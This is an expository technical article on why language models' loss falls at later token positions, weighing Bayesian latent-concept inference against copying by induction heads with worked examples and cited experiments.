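# Latent concept inference as an explanation of why language models predict later text better

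## Why later words are easier to predict, and two explanations

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Training on very large amounts of text adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that came next receives more probability. Trained models predict the later tokens of a document better than the earlier ones. One explanation is that the earlier text gradually reveals what kind of document it is. Another is that documents repeat themselves, and parts of the model copy what followed the same words earlier.

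The usual measure of prediction is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

$$L_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Loss is measured in nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that gave it a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3 nats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

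A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A drop of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, so that 10% becomes 15%. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly this improvement between the 50th and the 500th token in models of very different sizes. The figure is an average, though, and very different patterns can produce it. Every token might become 1.5 times as probable, or one token in ten might become 55 times as probable while the other nine stay the same. Successful copying would probably look more like the second pattern, and a better fit to the general character of the document more like the first.

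Any good predictor should show some fall in loss at later positions. When predicting token 101, a good predictor that sees all 100 earlier tokens does at least as well on average as one that sees only the latest 99, since it can ignore the extra token. If the text is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position, then predicting token 101 from the latest 99 tokens is the same problem as predicting token 100 from the 99 before it. So the average loss at position 101 can be no higher than at position 100. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the loss of any architecture that has learned its training data well cannot rise with position if the data are approximately stationary.

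How far and how fast the loss falls depends on the data. Riechers and colleagues showed this by training small models on artificial sequences. On tosses of a biased coin, the loss stayed flat because earlier tosses carry no information about later ones. On a sequence of 0s and 1s in which two 1s never appear in a row, the loss fell once, after the first symbol, and then stayed level. Real text keeps providing information for much longer. The argument does not establish what in the earlier text improves prediction, so it is compatible with both explanations.

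### Position in the text and time in training

Two curves appear in this literature, and they are easy to mix up because both describe "improvement with context".

To measure the position curve, researchers freeze one trained model, run it on many documents and plot the average loss at each token position. Kaplan and colleagues did this for contexts of 1,024 tokens and found that the loss falls roughly as a power law in position, so each doubling of the position lowers the loss by about the same proportion. They offered two possible reasons, long-range correlations in language and some more general feature of the architecture and its optimisation, but did not decide between them. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes the curve for language, and a similar one for video frames, as a power law plus a constant. For images, the loss was instead largest for the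 first pixels and near the centre of the picture, so a position curve reflects both how much context precedes each position and what tends to appear there. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) turns the power law into a hypothesis about language itself, that uncertainty about the next token decays in this way as the available context grows.

The other curve has training time on its horizontal axis. To draw it, researchers reduce each position curve to a single number, repeat the measurement on snapshots of the model saved during training, and plot the numbers in order. Olsson and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues with the approach of studying in-context learning through the loss at different positions, and they took the 500th and the 50th token as their two points. They called the result the in-context learning score and defined it as the loss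 at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, which makes improvement a negative number. Elsewhere in the same paper they subtract the other way round. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reversed the sign and proposed a plainer name, the token-loss difference:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

On this convention a positive value means that the later token is easier, and 0.4 nats of improvement is +0.4.

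The two curves can have quite different shapes. A model's position curve may be smooth even though most of its slope developed within a short stretch of training, as Olsson and colleagues observed early in their runs. The difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 can also miss how much better one model is than another. After that early stretch, this difference was nearly the same for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the large model predicted better at every position. Most of the large model's advantage had already formed within the first ten tokens, before the range being compared.

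### Inferring what kind of document it is

A latent concept is a property of a whole document that the text never states but that shapes its words. Language is the clearest example, since almost every word on a French page depends on the page being in French. A topic such as river fishing makes "trout" more likely. The style of a legal contract favours "shall" over "will", and the format of a recipe makes a quantity likely at the start of each line in the list of ingredients. The term goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which modelled a document as generated by drawing a concept at random and then generating all the tokens under that same concept.

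According to the first explanation, the loss falls because the model infers the latent concept behind the text. At the first token, its predictions have to cover many kinds of document, so they spread their probability thinly. Each further token fits some concepts better than others, and the predictions shift towards the ones that fit (in the ideal case by Bayes' rule). Once the concept is nearly certain, the model predicts almost as well as if it had been given the concept at the start. Xie and colleagues use the example of short biographies, which typically move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was a German", a model whose predictions already fit a biography will give "physicist" substantial probability, even if that word has not yet appeared in the text.

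Olsson and colleagues call their two token positions somewhat arbitrary, but they justify the earlier one, token 50, on the grounds that some basic properties of the text, such as its language and document type, are already established by then. If so, the token-loss difference leaves out the concept inference that happens before token 50. It can still capture inference about finer properties that take longer to identify, such as a narrow topic or an author's habits.

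### Copying what came before

The second explanation relies on induction heads, which are components of transformers, the type of network used in most current language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. At each position, a head gives the available tokens attention weights that add up to one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern already seen. If the context contains A B and then A again, the head makes B more likely. This usually takes two heads in different layers.

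1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies to each position information about the token just before it. The position of B now carries a record that A preceded it.
2. At the second A, the induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds B, attends to it and raises the probability of B as the next token.

The first step is why a standard transformer needs two layers. The induction head has to attend to B based on the token before it, but a single head alone compares the current token only with B itself. Olsson and colleagues also report signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of A and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

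The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. This gives a clean test, the prefix-matching score. Take $s$ random tokens, repeat them, and measure how much of its attention the head gives to the token an induction head should attend to. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

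where $a_{j,k}$ is the attention from position $j$ to position $k$. Position $s+i$ holds the second copy of the $i$-th token, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy. A head that always attended to the right place would score 1. Random tokens are useful here because no knowledge of grammar or of common phrases could guide the head to the right place. The score covers only the matching half of the job, however. Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to as well, and in their larger models they found a few heads that match well but lower it.

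According to the copying explanation, later tokens are easier to predict because there is more earlier text to copy. At token 50, few pairs of tokens have occurred, so an induction head seldom finds a match. By token 500, names, technical terms and stock phrases have already appeared. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the name "Dursley" splits into several tokens, and after its first appearance a model can complete the name from the first token. This doesn't require knowledge of the topic or genre. Copying can also make predictions worse. After two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads assigns a lower probability to the first "Mrs Potter" than the same model did before those heads formed.

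Both explanations can be true of different tokens in the same document. In a biography of Einstein, concept inference could explain why the first "physicist" is easier to predict, and copying could explain why "Einstein" is easier to predict the second time it follows "Albert". How much of the improvement each explains is an open question. The share of copyable tokens gives a rough indication of how much copying could explain. A token is copyable if it and the token before it form a pair that has already appeared in the context. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data, 41.7 billion tokens from a large public text collection, the Pile, were copyable.

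That percentage doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from copying. Many copyable tokens are easy to predict anyway. For example, a model can predict "of the" well without an earlier occurrence. Concept inference may also raise the probability of a token that happens to be copyable. On the other hand, something like copying can help with tokens that aren't copyable in this strict sense. Olsson and colleagues think the same heads also match words that are merely similar to the current one, in which case something like copying would also use some information about topic and style.

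### Falling loss and few-shot accuracy

The phrase "in-context learning" can mean either falling loss within a document or completing a task from examples in a prompt, and people often cite evidence about one as evidence about the other. In a few-shot prompt, a user writes several solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo". Researchers measure this ability by accuracy, the share of prompts that the model completes correctly. They measure loss within a document over all the tokens of ordinary text, very few of which are answers to such a task.

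Olsson and colleagues chose falling loss as their measure because it is more general and does not depend on which tasks are selected. They expected it to correlate on average with few-shot ability, but conceded that it does not isolate any particular behaviour.

Yin and Steinhardt tested how closely the two are related by ablation, which means disabling parts of a model to see what they contribute. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they replaced the output of selected heads with its average. They ablated both induction heads and function-vector heads; the output of a function-vector head compactly encodes the task that the prompt demonstrates. The two sets barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so in the decisive comparison, when ablating one type, they spared the top heads of the other. In models above one billion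 parameters, ablating induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads hurt it substantially. In models above 345 million parameters, however, ablating induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as the models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either type affected it little more than ablating random heads did.

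A mechanism can therefore matter a lot for few-shot prompts but little for the fall in loss over a document. This distinction matters for concept inference because Xie and colleagues were trying to explain why few-shot prompts work. They argued that a model that learned to infer the concept behind a document will also infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt. Their argument assumes that the model makes this inference within documents, so its success on few-shot prompts is at best indirect evidence that such inference accounts for the 0.4-nat fall in loss.

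## How inferring a hidden property of the document lowers the loss

Suppose a model has learned how likely each token is in every kind of document, but doesn't know which kind it is reading. Probability theory then fixes the best prediction. Take the probability of the next token under each latent concept, multiply it by the current probability of that concept, and add up the products:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_c p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})\; p(c \mid x_{<t})$$

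Here $c$ is a concept and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. The second factor is the posterior, the probability of the concept given the text so far. Before the first token, it equals the prior, the share of training documents with that concept. Xie and colleagues write the sum as an integral so that it also covers concepts that vary continuously.

After each new token, Bayes' rule multiplies each concept's posterior probability by the probability that the concept gave to the token, then rescales the results to add up to one. The next prediction is the average of the concepts' predictions, weighted by these posteriors. If training documents really do come from a mixture of concepts, no other predictions have a lower average loss, so training pushes the network towards them. The network doesn't need a list of concepts or any particular calculation to make them.

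### Evidence adds up token by token

With only two concepts, it is easier to follow the odds than the probabilities. Let $G$ be German and $E$ be English. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p(G \mid x_{\le t})}{p(E \mid x_{\le t})} = \ln\frac{p(G)}{p(E)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln\frac{p(x_i \mid G, x_{<i})}{p(x_i \mid E, x_{<i})}$$

Each token shifts the log-odds of German over English by a different amount. "Schmetterling" raises them a lot, "in" raises them little because both languages use it, and an English name in a German article can lower them. When the text is German, the average shift at a position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) between the German prediction and the English one, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. KL divergence is never negative, so on average the evidence favors German or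 is neutral.

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.9 for English and 0.1 for German, then reads a German text in which each token supplies 0.5 nats of evidence for German. (In real text, the amount would vary a lot from token to token.) The log-odds for German start at $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2, and rise by 5 over ten tokens to 2.8, which is a posterior probability of about 0.94.

| German tokens read | Log-odds for German | Posterior for German | Excess loss on the next token (nats) |
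|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 7.8 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

The last column gives the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a predictor that knew from the start that the text was German. It follows directly from Bayes' rule, which can be rearranged to give

$$\ln\frac{p(x_t \mid G, x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})} = \ln p(G \mid x_{\le t}) - \ln p(G \mid x_{<t})$$

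The left side is the excess loss on token $t$, and the right side is how much that token raised the log posterior for German. Once the model has identified the language, further tokens can't raise the posterior, so the excess loss is zero.

Adding these differences over the whole document cancels everything except the first and last terms, so the total excess loss is $\ln p(G \mid \text{document}) - \ln 0.1$. Since no probability can exceed 1, the total can't exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, however long the document is and however unevenly the evidence arrives. In the example, the excess loss has already reached 2.24 nats by the tenth token, so all later tokens combined can add at most about 0.06 nats.

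The 2.3-nat limit covers only the extra loss from not knowing the language. The German predictor may itself improve over the course of the document, for instance by copying names that have already appeared, and the limit doesn't include that improvement. The limit also assumes perfect updating. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) shows that if documents come from the mixture, an imperfect model's expected additional loss compared with the ideal Bayesian predictor is the sum, over positions, of the average KL divergence between the ideal prediction and the model's. A real model's total loss can therefore exceed the German predictor's by more than 2.3 nats, but anything beyond that comes from poor inference or poor prediction of German.

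### The theory of Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues worked with artificial text generated by hidden Markov models, because nobody knows the full set of concepts in real text or their probabilities. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at every step according to fixed transition probabilities, and each state emits tokens with its own probabilities. The concept $\theta$ sets the transition probabilities. Each training document comes from the model for one concept, so the training data are a mixture of hidden Markov models.

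Their theorem concerns few-shot prompts with $n$ solved examples of $k$ tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The same concept $\theta^*$ generates all the examples. In the mixture formula, the weight of any other concept $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ is its relative prior multiplied by

$$\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)} = e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$$

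where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. This is the same addition of evidence as in the German text, counted by example instead of by token. If $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative value, the weight of $\theta$ shrinks exponentially as examples are added, and in the end only $\theta^*$ matters.

The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but a prompt that lists people and their nationalities does so at every line break. These jumps can supply misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues therefore require the concept to be distinguishable, which means that for every other concept $\theta$,

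$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence against $\theta$ in the $k$ tokens of one example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the delimiter and the unusual way an example starts. Longer examples add terms on the left but don't change the right side. If the condition holds, the model's most likely answer converges to the correct one as the number of examples grows. Concepts that fail the condition must make predictions close to those of $\theta^*$, and under some further assumptions the error they cause shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

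An ordinary document has no artificial joins, so the two error terms don't apply, and any steady difference between the concepts is eventually enough to tell them apart. In this respect, concept inference should be easier in documents than in prompts.

The theorem assumes that the model has matched the training distribution exactly, but Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) showed in *Position* that even a tiny mismatch can matter. For any tolerance, however small, and for long enough prompts, they constructed a distribution that stays within that tolerance of the mixture in KL divergence but gives the wrong answer. This is possible because long prompts are so improbable in the training data that mistakes on them barely raise the loss. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns from examples in a prompt, and they conclude that the explanation must also involve the kinds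 of solution that training tends to find.

The objection is much weaker when applied to the fall in loss within documents. The KL divergence over a whole document is the sum of the average divergences at each position. If a model is within 0.01 nats of the mixture over whole documents, the gaps between its expected loss and the ideal loss therefore add up to at most 0.01 nats across all positions. A model can hardly predict such documents well without inferring the concept, but it has to extrapolate from them to succeed on prompts.

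Another objection is that the theory leaves out how a transformer would do the inference. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, point out that the direct calculation needs about $2n$ matrix multiplications in sequence, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They proved that in a similar setting the Bayesian answer approaches a weighted average of the answers in the prompt, with more weight on examples that resemble the question. An attention head can compute roughly this. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used the attention weights of individual heads to average the sentiment labels in a prompt, and the best heads reproduced the model's prediction up to 89.2% of the time. On this account, a head could carry out inference by something close to copying, at least in prompts.

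### Experiments on artificial documents

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC, with 5 equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on it, using vocabularies of 50, 100 or 150 tokens, and tested them on prompts containing 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. The correct answer was always the most likely next token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples.

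They then changed the data for a 4-layer transformer to find out which features mattered.

- *One concept.* When all the training documents came from a single concept, more examples did not improve accuracy. The mixture formula then has only one term, so there is nothing for the examples to reveal.
- *Random transitions.* Training on random sequences that contained every possible pair of adjacent tokens didn't work either. Variety alone was not enough without concepts that persisted through a document.
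- *Unseen concepts.* When the training data were left as they were but the prompts came from 5 new concepts, in-context learning failed again.

The failure on unseen concepts distinguishes concept inference from the copying that induction heads do. Concept inference selects among concepts the model already knows, and Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a concept whose prior is zero, whereas copying works even on arbitrary new tokens. A prompt with 64 examples of 10 tokens contains 640 tokens from a vocabulary of only 50, so many token pairs must recur. A model that had learned a general copying rule should have used them to predict somewhat better, even under a new concept. The failure suggests that this transformer had learned the five concepts and little else that would transfer. Xie and colleagues mention that language models might handle some unseen concepts by copying, if they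 learn it as a general operation that can be combined with new content.

Models trained on GINC also showed some of the oddities of few-shot prompting in large models. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. With 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, adding a few examples lowered accuracy below the level with none, and adding more restored it. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure initially distracts the model, which would fit the error terms in their condition.

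### Inference without attention heads

Xie and colleagues also trained LSTMs on GINC. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. It has no attention heads, so it can't have induction heads. The results below are for a vocabulary of 50 and 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

| Model | Parameters | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
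|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM also scored highest with the larger vocabularies, though at 150 tokens it beat the best transformer by less than one point. A network can therefore learn from the examples in a prompt without induction heads, at least when the examples come from a concept it has seen in training.

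Olsson and colleagues say this result seems to conflict with their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They suspect that a transformer's structure doesn't help with the artificial data and that LSTMs may be better at simulating hidden Markov models. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that an LSTM has an advantage because it updates its memory at each token much as a hidden Markov model moves from state to state. Olsson and colleagues expect transformers to do better on natural text, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, and they expect induction heads to be a major reason.

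The reply is plausible, and it limits what GINC can show about real language models. It doesn't affect the narrower point that concept inference and induction heads can occur separately. If concept inference and copying both help predict natural text, a transformer could do both, and its advantage over LSTMs there might come from copying even if the two architectures infer the topic and language equally well.

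A more basic limitation of GINC for explaining the position curve is that the experiments measured accuracy on prompts, which can be only loosely related to loss. In the table, the LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers but a much higher accuracy. The earlier calculation helps explain why. With five equally likely concepts, not knowing the concept adds at most $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, to an ideal predictor's total loss over a whole document, and these documents average about 10,000 tokens. Inferring the concept well or badly therefore hardly changes the average loss. Natural documents have far more concepts, on many levels, and the GINC results can't show how much inferring them lowers the loss.

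*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the theorem holds under specified assumptions and doesn't establish that arbitrary natural-language prompts lead to Bayesian inference. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained language models update as Bayes' rule requires.

### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

If someone could predict that tomorrow's evidence would on average make them more confident of rain, they should already be more confident today. A Bayesian's expected future belief therefore equals their present belief, and a sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests models that reason in words for this property by measuring whether the change in a model's belief can be predicted from its initial belief.

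Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the property to next-token predictions. Their test is for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a coin. For such data, a Bayesian's prediction for the next observation $Z_{n+1}$ must equal its prediction for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

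A model that has seen 50 tosses of a coin might give heads a probability of 0.6. If it then generates further tosses itself, feeding each one back into the context, its prediction averaged over many such runs should stay at 0.6, because its own output contains no new information about the coin. A drift in this average would mean that the model's predictions were changing without evidence.

Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When the models continued a series of 50 coin tosses with 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. They deviated more often when they generated 100 tosses instead of 25. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on short texts about patients'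 symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

This rules out the claim that the models are exact Bayesian learners for exchangeable data. It is weaker evidence against concept inference in documents, which are not exchangeable because word order affects meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A perfect Bayesian predictor of documents could fail the coin test. Some of the sequences of heads and tails in its training data were probably invented by people, whose choices depend on what they have just written. If the predictor gives some weight to the possibility that a person invented the sequence, its predictions depend on the order of the tosses and may drift. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are small, synthetic and unlike common language tasks. They also note that a small chance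 of error at each step adds up over a long sequence, which is why they concentrated on short ones.

Chlon and colleagues reply that the deviations should be judged by how much loss they add. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random symbols and compared the next prediction with the exact Bayesian one, after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's prediction. The 7-billion-parameter model's additional loss was 0.014 nats with two possible symbols and 0.027 nats with four, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was a little over half that. When the task was to continue numbers that followed a linear relationship, the smaller model's additional loss was much higher, at 0.09 to 0.22 nats even after 100 examples.

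An error of 0.014 nats per token is small compared with the position curve's drop of about 0.4 nats between the 50th and the 500th token. But over about 170 tokens it adds up to 2.3 nats, the most that the ideal model in the German example could ever lose by not knowing the concept. Being close to Bayesian at each position is therefore enough to produce a realistic position curve, but not to keep the total extra loss within the fixed limit that ideal inference guarantees.

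Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that every model they tested started out biased towards heads. Telling the models that the coin was biased did little to correct their predictions, especially for models without instruction tuning, but showing them tosses moved the predictions in the right direction. Three tosses helped noticeably, though even 100 did not make the predictions fully match the coin's bias.

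Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through a sequence of 100 tosses, from 75% heads to 25%. They fitted the models' predictions with a version of Bayes' rule that discounts old evidence, multiplying the weight of all earlier tosses by a factor $\gamma$ at every new toss. Standard updating has $\gamma = 1$. The best-fitting values of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. They describe the models as making local Bayesian updates with a shortened horizon. Discounting can be reasonable, since a Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also give more weight to recent tosses.

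If a model discounted evidence about a document's language in the same way, the log-odds in the German example, with 0.5 nats of new evidence per token, would level off at $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ instead of growing without limit. At $\gamma = 0.88$ they would stop near 4.2, a posterior of 0.985, and the excess loss would stay at about 0.006 nats per token. At $\gamma = 0.31$ the posterior would never exceed 0.67, and the excess loss would stay at about 0.14 nats per token. In both cases the total excess loss would have no upper limit, and the position curve would flatten early. Coin tosses are a poor guide to the size of the discount in documents, where a model has had far more training, but a discount of any size would weaken inference about properties for which evidence accumulates slowly.

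More recent work suggests that some violations are temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, leaving its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. *Position* (2025), a different paper from the one by Reizinger and colleagues, reports that prior-fitted networks, which are trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction, similarly show a slight violation in the first few steps and then stabilize.

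Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. They suggest that the earlier answers summarize the model's own uncertainty. The average could also stabilize for a simpler reason, which is that the model tends to repeat its earlier answers in proportion to how often they have occurred. Copying and inference are hardest to tell apart in text like this, where answers repeat.

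Small transformers trained for the purpose agree most clearly with Bayes' rule. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes how Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2026) compared such models with exactly calculated posteriors in controlled tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". It takes the results as evidence that a trained sequence model can approximate Bayesian prediction. For large models trained on natural text, the coin and number experiments support a looser description, in which predictions move in the direction the evidence warrants but start from a poor point and give too much weight to what came last.

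## How large a drop over token positions inference can produce

In the German example, not knowing the language could add at most 2.3 nats to an ideal predictor's total loss on the document. The same reasoning gives a limit for any number of unknown latent concepts, which helps to judge whether inferring them could produce the observed drop of about 0.4 nats between tokens 50 and 500. Under simple assumptions, coarse properties such as language and genre are far too few to produce this drop, but a large number of finer properties could.

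### A fixed budget for the whole document

Let $\Delta_t$ be the excess loss at position $t$, averaged over all documents. It equals the information that token $t$ carries about the concept $C$ beyond what the earlier tokens already carried. Over a document of $T$ tokens, these amounts add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(C; x_t \mid x_{<t}) = I(C; x_1, \dots, x_T) \;\le\; H(C)$$

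Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The entropy of the concept, $H(C) = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$, measures the uncertainty about it before the first token. The tokens can't remove more uncertainty than there was, so the excess losses can't add up to more than $H(C)$. For $N$ equally likely concepts, the entropy is $\ln N$, which is 0.7 nats for two concepts and 6.9 nats for a thousand. The entropy is lower if some concepts are more common than others.

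Data compression also shows the limit. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the sum of a model's next-token losses equals the length of a prequential code, a compressed file whose sender and receiver run the same predictor and update it after every item. The sender could instead begin the file with a label for the document's type, then encode the text with a predictor that knows the type. With 1,000 equally likely types, the label takes about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. An ideal predictor without the label never needs a file longer than the label and encoded text combined, so not knowing the type adds at most about 6.9 nats to its total loss over the document.

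The code length is the area under the curve of loss against token position. Elmoznino and colleagues relate how fast this curve falls to the complexity of what the predictor has to learn from the context. A simple pattern takes few examples to learn, so the loss drops early and the area above the curve's final level is small.

For stationary text, Riechers and colleagues give a related identity that doesn't involve concepts. The amount by which the ideal loss at each position exceeds its long-run level, summed over the first $L$ tokens, equals the mutual information between those tokens and everything after them. A name that will recur adds to this sum just as a hint of the topic does, so the area under a measured position curve combines the effects described by both explanations.

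### How quickly the excess loss falls

With a few distinct concepts, the excess loss falls roughly exponentially, because the log-odds grow steadily and the weight on the wrong concepts therefore shrinks by a roughly constant factor per token. In the German example, with 0.5 nats of evidence per token, each further token eventually multiplies that weight by about 0.6. After 50 tokens, less than a billionth of it would remain.

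A property that matters a lot for prediction can also be identified quickly. With two concepts, the average excess loss on a token is at most the evidence that the token supplies, multiplied by the probability still given to the wrong concept. If knowing the property would improve prediction by 0.4 nats per token, each token must therefore supply at least 0.4 nats of evidence about it. Ten such tokens supply 4 nats, which is usually enough to decide between two alternatives. Properties that take hundreds of tokens to identify affect the prediction of each token only slightly.

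Riechers and colleagues checked whether trained networks follow curves of this kind. For a range of artificial sources, they calculated the ideal loss at every position by tracking a belief state, the probabilities of the source's hidden states given the symbols so far. They then trained small transformers on sequences from each source, and the measured loss curves approached the calculated ones as training went on.

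One of their sources had a memory of five symbols, and the loss stopped falling after the fifth symbol. Another produced 1s only in runs of even length. A reader who starts in the middle of a run can't tell whether an odd or an even number of 1s is still to come until the first 0 appears. The chance that no 0 has appeared yet shrinks exponentially with position, and the excess loss shrinks with it. In both cases every sequence comes from the same source, so there is no document-level concept to infer, and the loss falls because the reader is working out its place in a pattern.

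The main argument concerns training data that mix several sources, with each sequence coming from only one of them. Riechers and colleagues call such data non-ergodic because even a very long sequence doesn't reveal the statistics of the whole collection. Predicting such data well requires inferring the source, as with Xie and colleagues' mixture of concepts. Ordinary next-token training therefore produces predictions that improve with context whenever the sources differ, whatever the architecture.

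Riechers and colleagues' minimal example is a bag of $N$ coins with biases spaced evenly between 0 and 1. Each training sequence is a series of tosses of one coin from the bag. When they tested the trained models on a fair coin, the loss rose at first, because the first toss always makes a biased coin look more likely. It then fell, eventually exponentially if the bag held only three coins, but much more slowly if it held many. The excess loss after $n$ tosses, averaged over all the coins in a very large bag, approached $1/(2n)$.

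This power law is not peculiar to coins. Suppose that the text depends on a continuous property, such as how formal the author is. After $n$ tokens, the squared error of a good estimate is about $1/(nF)$, where $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly each token depends on the property. A small error $\delta$ in the estimate costs about $F\delta^2/2$ nats on the next token. Multiplying the two cancels $F$, and for $d$ such properties the costs add up:

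$$\Delta_n \approx \frac{F}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{nF} = \frac{1}{2n} \quad\text{for one property,} \qquad \Delta_n \approx \frac{d}{2n} \quad\text{for } d \text{ of them}$$

The approximation holds only once there is enough text to estimate every property reasonably well, and properties with weak effects take more text to estimate. The sum of $d/(2n)$ over token positions has no finite limit, because specifying a continuous property exactly would take infinitely many digits. The sum grows like $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$.

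Natural text has many kinds of properties. Riechers and colleagues describe a hierarchy of them, from language through genre and author to attitude, and distinguish several ways in which two sources can differ. If one source uses words that the other never uses, a single word can reveal the source. If both use the same words but one never produces certain sequences, the reader has to wait until one of those sequences appears. If they differ only in how often things occur, the reader's uncertainty shrinks gradually and never quite disappears.

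If some properties are inferred quickly and others slowly, the total excess loss can fall more slowly than any single exponential. It can fall even more slowly than $1/n$ if longer texts keep adding relevant properties. For example, if the number of relevant properties grew as $n^{0.7}$, so that a text ten times as long involved five times as many, the excess loss would be proportional to $n^{-0.3}$.

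### What a drop of 0.4 nats would require

The figures below are rough arithmetic from the entropy limit and the $d/(2n)$ rule, not published estimates. They assume an ideal predictor and a text whose tokens are drawn independently from a distribution set by the concept, so their order is random.

Under these assumptions each token tells the reader no more about the concept, on average, than the token before it did. The excess loss at token 50 is therefore no larger than at any of the 49 earlier tokens, and the first 50 excess losses add up to at least $50\,\Delta_{50}$. Since they can't exceed the entropy,

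$$\Delta_{50} \le \frac{H(C)}{50}$$

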